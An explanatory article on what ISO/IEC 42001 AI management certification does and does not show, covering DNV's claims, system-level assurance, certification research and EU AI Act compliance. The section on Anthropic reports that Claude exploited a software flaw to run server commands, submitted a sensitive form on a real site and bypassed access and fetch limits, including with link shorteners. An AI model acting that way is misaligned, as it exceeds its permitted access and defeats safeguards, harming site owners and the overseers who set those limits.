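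A sound process can still produce an unsafe system. Suppose the CV-screening firm follows all its procedures, and its tool shortlists women and men at similar rates. But the tool marks down applicants with foreign degrees, and nobody has thought to test for this. These applicants never learn why no employer called, so they don't complain, and the firm's monitoring doesn't detect the problem. An auditor might spot the gap in the impact assessment, but if she misses it too, the firm gets its certificate. The firm could even find the fault and keep selling the tool if the harm fell within limits that it had set and the auditor had accepted.

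Finding and correcting faults works best when the harm is small, visible and reversible. It is a poor safeguard for software that sets drug doses, because the first failure could kill someone. Doctors need strong evidence about such a system before they use it, however well the developer runs its business.

Still, the firm that overlooked foreign degrees would probably have missed more without an impact assessment. A certificate can therefore be a reason to expect fewer faults, but it does not prove that a particular system is safe.

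### What DNV says about the certificate

DNV's descriptions of the certificate conflict. In its announcement about Metyis, DNV wrote that certified organisations can independently demonstrate that they use "safe, ethically responsible and reliable AI applications". Savini told her audience in June 2026 that an AI system is a product or service, and that ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not certify either.

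Her remark that the audit mainly examines AI systems doesn't contradict this, if auditors look at the systems to find out whether the management system works. Similarly, a hygiene inspector checks the food in a restaurant's fridge to judge how the kitchen is run, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that any particular dish is safe.

The Metyis announcement is harder to defend. It is true only if "safe" means that the company has set its own safety criteria and can show that it applies them, and most readers would not understand the word that way. Massimo Alvaro, who runs DNV Business Assurance in Italy, was more careful when he told Rusconi in *Artificial intelligence in companies* that DNV judges whether an organisation complies with precise requirements. Rusconi describes the assessment as a snapshot of how the organisation intends to manage its risks.

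Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a client also may not put a management system certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use the mark in any other way that suggests the product conforms to a standard. The client may state on the packaging or in accompanying information that it has a certified management system. The statement must name the client, the standard and the certification body, and must not imply that the product is certified.

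The same rule should apply to a badge on a software login screen. The CV-screening firm could write on its website that DNV has certified its AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001, but it could not advertise "ISO 42001-certified CV screening". The Metyis announcement doesn't put a mark on a product, but it gives much the same impression that the rule is meant to prevent.

### Evidence about a single system

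DNV also has a method for assuring AI systems themselves, a recommended practice called *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671). It came out in 2023, three months before ISO/IEC 42001, and explicitly excludes the assurance of organisations, including their management systems and work processes.

The method starts with a claim about a system, such as "System X is safe". According to Hafver, the people doing the assurance support the claim with smaller claims, evidence and stated assumptions, and explain how these lead to the conclusion. For the CV-screening tool, the claim might be that it does not disadvantage older applicants for office jobs. The evidence could include a test on thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. One assumption might be that a recruiter reads every CV before rejecting anyone. An employer who lets the tool reject applicants automatically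 could see that the argument doesn't cover how it uses the tool, whereas a certificate would give the employer no such argument to check.

As well as the model, the practice covers behaviour that emerges when AI components interact with other components, people and their surroundings, according to DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* web page. A scoring model could be accurate in a laboratory and still do harm because tired recruiters trust its scores too much. Several companies may be responsible for parts of one system, so each can produce its own "assurance module", and agreements between the companies keep the modules consistent. For example, the supplier of a language model, the firm that builds the CV tool on it and the employer could each provide part of the argument.

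This is much closer to what most people mean by showing that a system is safe, since whoever makes the claim has to produce evidence about that system. But any organisation can use the practice, including the developer, so an argument built with it is not necessarily independent. The argument can also miss the same things as an impact assessment, because nobody gathers evidence about foreign degrees if nobody raises the subject.

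In its position paper *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, DNV goes further than in its similarly titled recommended practice. It says AI brings risks that "cannot be managed through static compliance or one‑time assessments", because systems learn, change often and interact with people. DNV wants assurance to continue throughout a system's life and to work alongside MLOps, the routines engineers use to deploy, monitor and update machine-learning models.

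ISO/IEC 42001 also requires continual monitoring, so it would be unfair to read this criticism as DNV's verdict on its own certificates. However, the client does most of that monitoring unobserved. The same criticism applies to a single product test, especially if nobody repeats it after an update. DNV's framework has four levels: the AI component, the system that contains it, the context in which people use it, and governance. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly provides evidence about governance.

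### Do certified companies cause less harm?

Researchers have tested whether a certificate shows that a workplace is safe. OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing occupational health and safety, and the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required certain processes and procedures. LRQA's *The Future in Focus* acknowledges that this kind of certification does not require any particular level of safety performance.

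*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) compared certified and uncertified workplaces in the United States between 1995 and 2016, using certifiers' records and injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to a podcast episode on the research, *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, ten certification bodies supplied the names, addresses and dates for just over 1,300 certifications. The injury data came from a yearly government survey that private workplaces are legally required to answer if they receive it, so the certifiers had no control over the outcome the study measured. Only some certified workplaces had usable injury data, and BSI says the analysis included roughly 300 of them.

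The researchers first found that workplaces seeking certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Because of this selection effect, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would have attributed existing differences in safety to certification.

To estimate the effect of certification, they matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been similarly likely to seek a certificate, then compared how the two groups changed over time. Suppose both groups start with 50 injuries a year, and injuries fall to 45 in the uncertified group and 36 in the certified group. Without certification, the certified group would probably have fallen to about 45 too, so the estimated effect of certification is a 20% reduction, from 45 to 36.

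Those injury counts are invented, but Viswanathan and colleagues do attribute a 20% reduction in all injury and illness cases to certification. For cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work, the reduction was 24%. The method can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a new factory manager might seek a certificate and replace dangerous machines in the same year, and the estimated effect of certification would then include the effect of the new machines.

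Selection helps a buyer who only wants a safer supplier, because the certificate points to workplaces that were safer to begin with. But a government deciding whether to make certification compulsory, or a large customer that requires it of all its suppliers, should count only the effect of certification itself. Once careless suppliers also have to get certified, a certificate no longer distinguishes the careful ones. If ISO/IEC 42001 becomes the "ticket-to-trade" that DNV has talked about, buyers may learn less from a certificate than they do now.

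Other research is less encouraging. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2018) studied 5,147 Spanish companies and found only a weak relationship between OHSAS 18001 certification and accident rates. They also found selection in the opposite direction, with companies that had worse records seeking certificates. Li examined accidents at American chemical plants in Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme, before and after the programme introduced third-party certification. The average effect on accidents was statistically insignificant, which doesn't rule out a small benefit but gives little support for certification.

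LRQA points out that earlier studies covered fewer organisations and sometimes had data only for whole companies, including parts without a certificate. The objection about size is weak against a study of more than 5,000 companies, but the inclusion of uncertified parts may explain some of the difference in results. BSI, which sells these certificates, wrote that the American research was able to "conclusively prove" the benefits of such a standard, a claim that one favourable study among mixed results doesn't justify.

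Even the 20% figure can't be assumed to apply to AI. An injured worker is hard to overlook, and the employer usually bears some of the cost, but applicants whom a CV tool wrongly rejects are much easier to miss. To repeat the American study for ISO/IEC 42001, researchers would need certified and uncertified companies to report harms in the same way, and far more companies than DNV's few dozen certified clients.

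### A certified AI developer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of frontier models, has a certificate from Schellman, a competitor of DNV. Schellman issued it under accreditation from ANAB, and Anthropic announced it on 13 January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

The certificate is very probably still valid. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, and a certificate from around January 2025 would normally last three years if the yearly audits went well. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also includes the certificate, in an entry created or renewed on 21 October 2025, but gives no certifier, scope or expiry date. A customer who needs to be sure can request the certificate from Anthropic.

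When it announced the certificate, Anthropic described it as independent validation of a framework that included "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". Twenty-one months later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

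Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

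The management system may have partly failed and partly done its job. Claude had live access to other people's websites and the restrictions did not hold, but Anthropic found the actions, disclosed them and removed one of the conditions that had allowed them. It is also unclear whether the certificate covers internal evaluations or only the products Anthropic sells.

The case shows that a developer can hold an accredited certificate while its models do things it did not intend. It doesn't show whether certification made such actions rarer, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without it. Comparing Anthropic with companies that disclose less doesn't help much either, since a developer that looks for problems and publishes them will seem worse than one that does neither.

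### Does certification establish compliance with the EU AI Act?

A certificate does not show that an AI system is safe. The EU AI Act sets requirements for individual high-risk AI systems, including hiring systems such as the CV-screening tool. These cover areas such as risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must also have a quality management system and put the AI system through a conformity assessment before placing it on the market. A certificate for the provider's AI management system does not replace that assessment.

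Savini made the same distinction, saying that the Act is mandatory and regulates AI, while an AI management system is voluntary and governs the management that produces the AI. DNV also acknowledges in its white paper that the Act has a "marked product focus", but adds that the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are in line with what the regulations require. A company that took the second remark as a promise of compliance could end up violating the Act.

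*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that ISO/IEC 42001 is "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act", though some of its clauses could be useful in a new standard. The brief gives its authors' own views, but the Commission's *General FAQ* also states that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

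The scientists also object that international AI standards tend to protect organisations' objectives, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Savini says ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to protect individuals, groups and society, not the organisation that adopts it. The standard requires an impact assessment, which supports her view, but it lets the organisation set its own limits for acceptable risk. The Joint Research Centre wants standards under the Act to give providers clear criteria for setting these limits and to require tests showing that their safeguards work.

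The Commission therefore requested a separate European standard for quality management, which was drafted as prEN 18286. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the European standards bodies adopted it as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026. The Commission's decision to cite it in the EU's Official Journal took effect on 14 October.

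The European Commission explains that a provider that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the provider does not comply. ISO/IEC 42001 has been a European standard since March 2026, but that status does not create this presumption without a citation under the Act.

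Companies have some time to adjust because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should be able to reuse some of its work, such as its document control and internal audits, but it would still have to check its management system against EN 18286 to benefit from the presumption. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that this standard mainly supports compliance with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The CV-screening firm would also need evidence that the tool itself meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.
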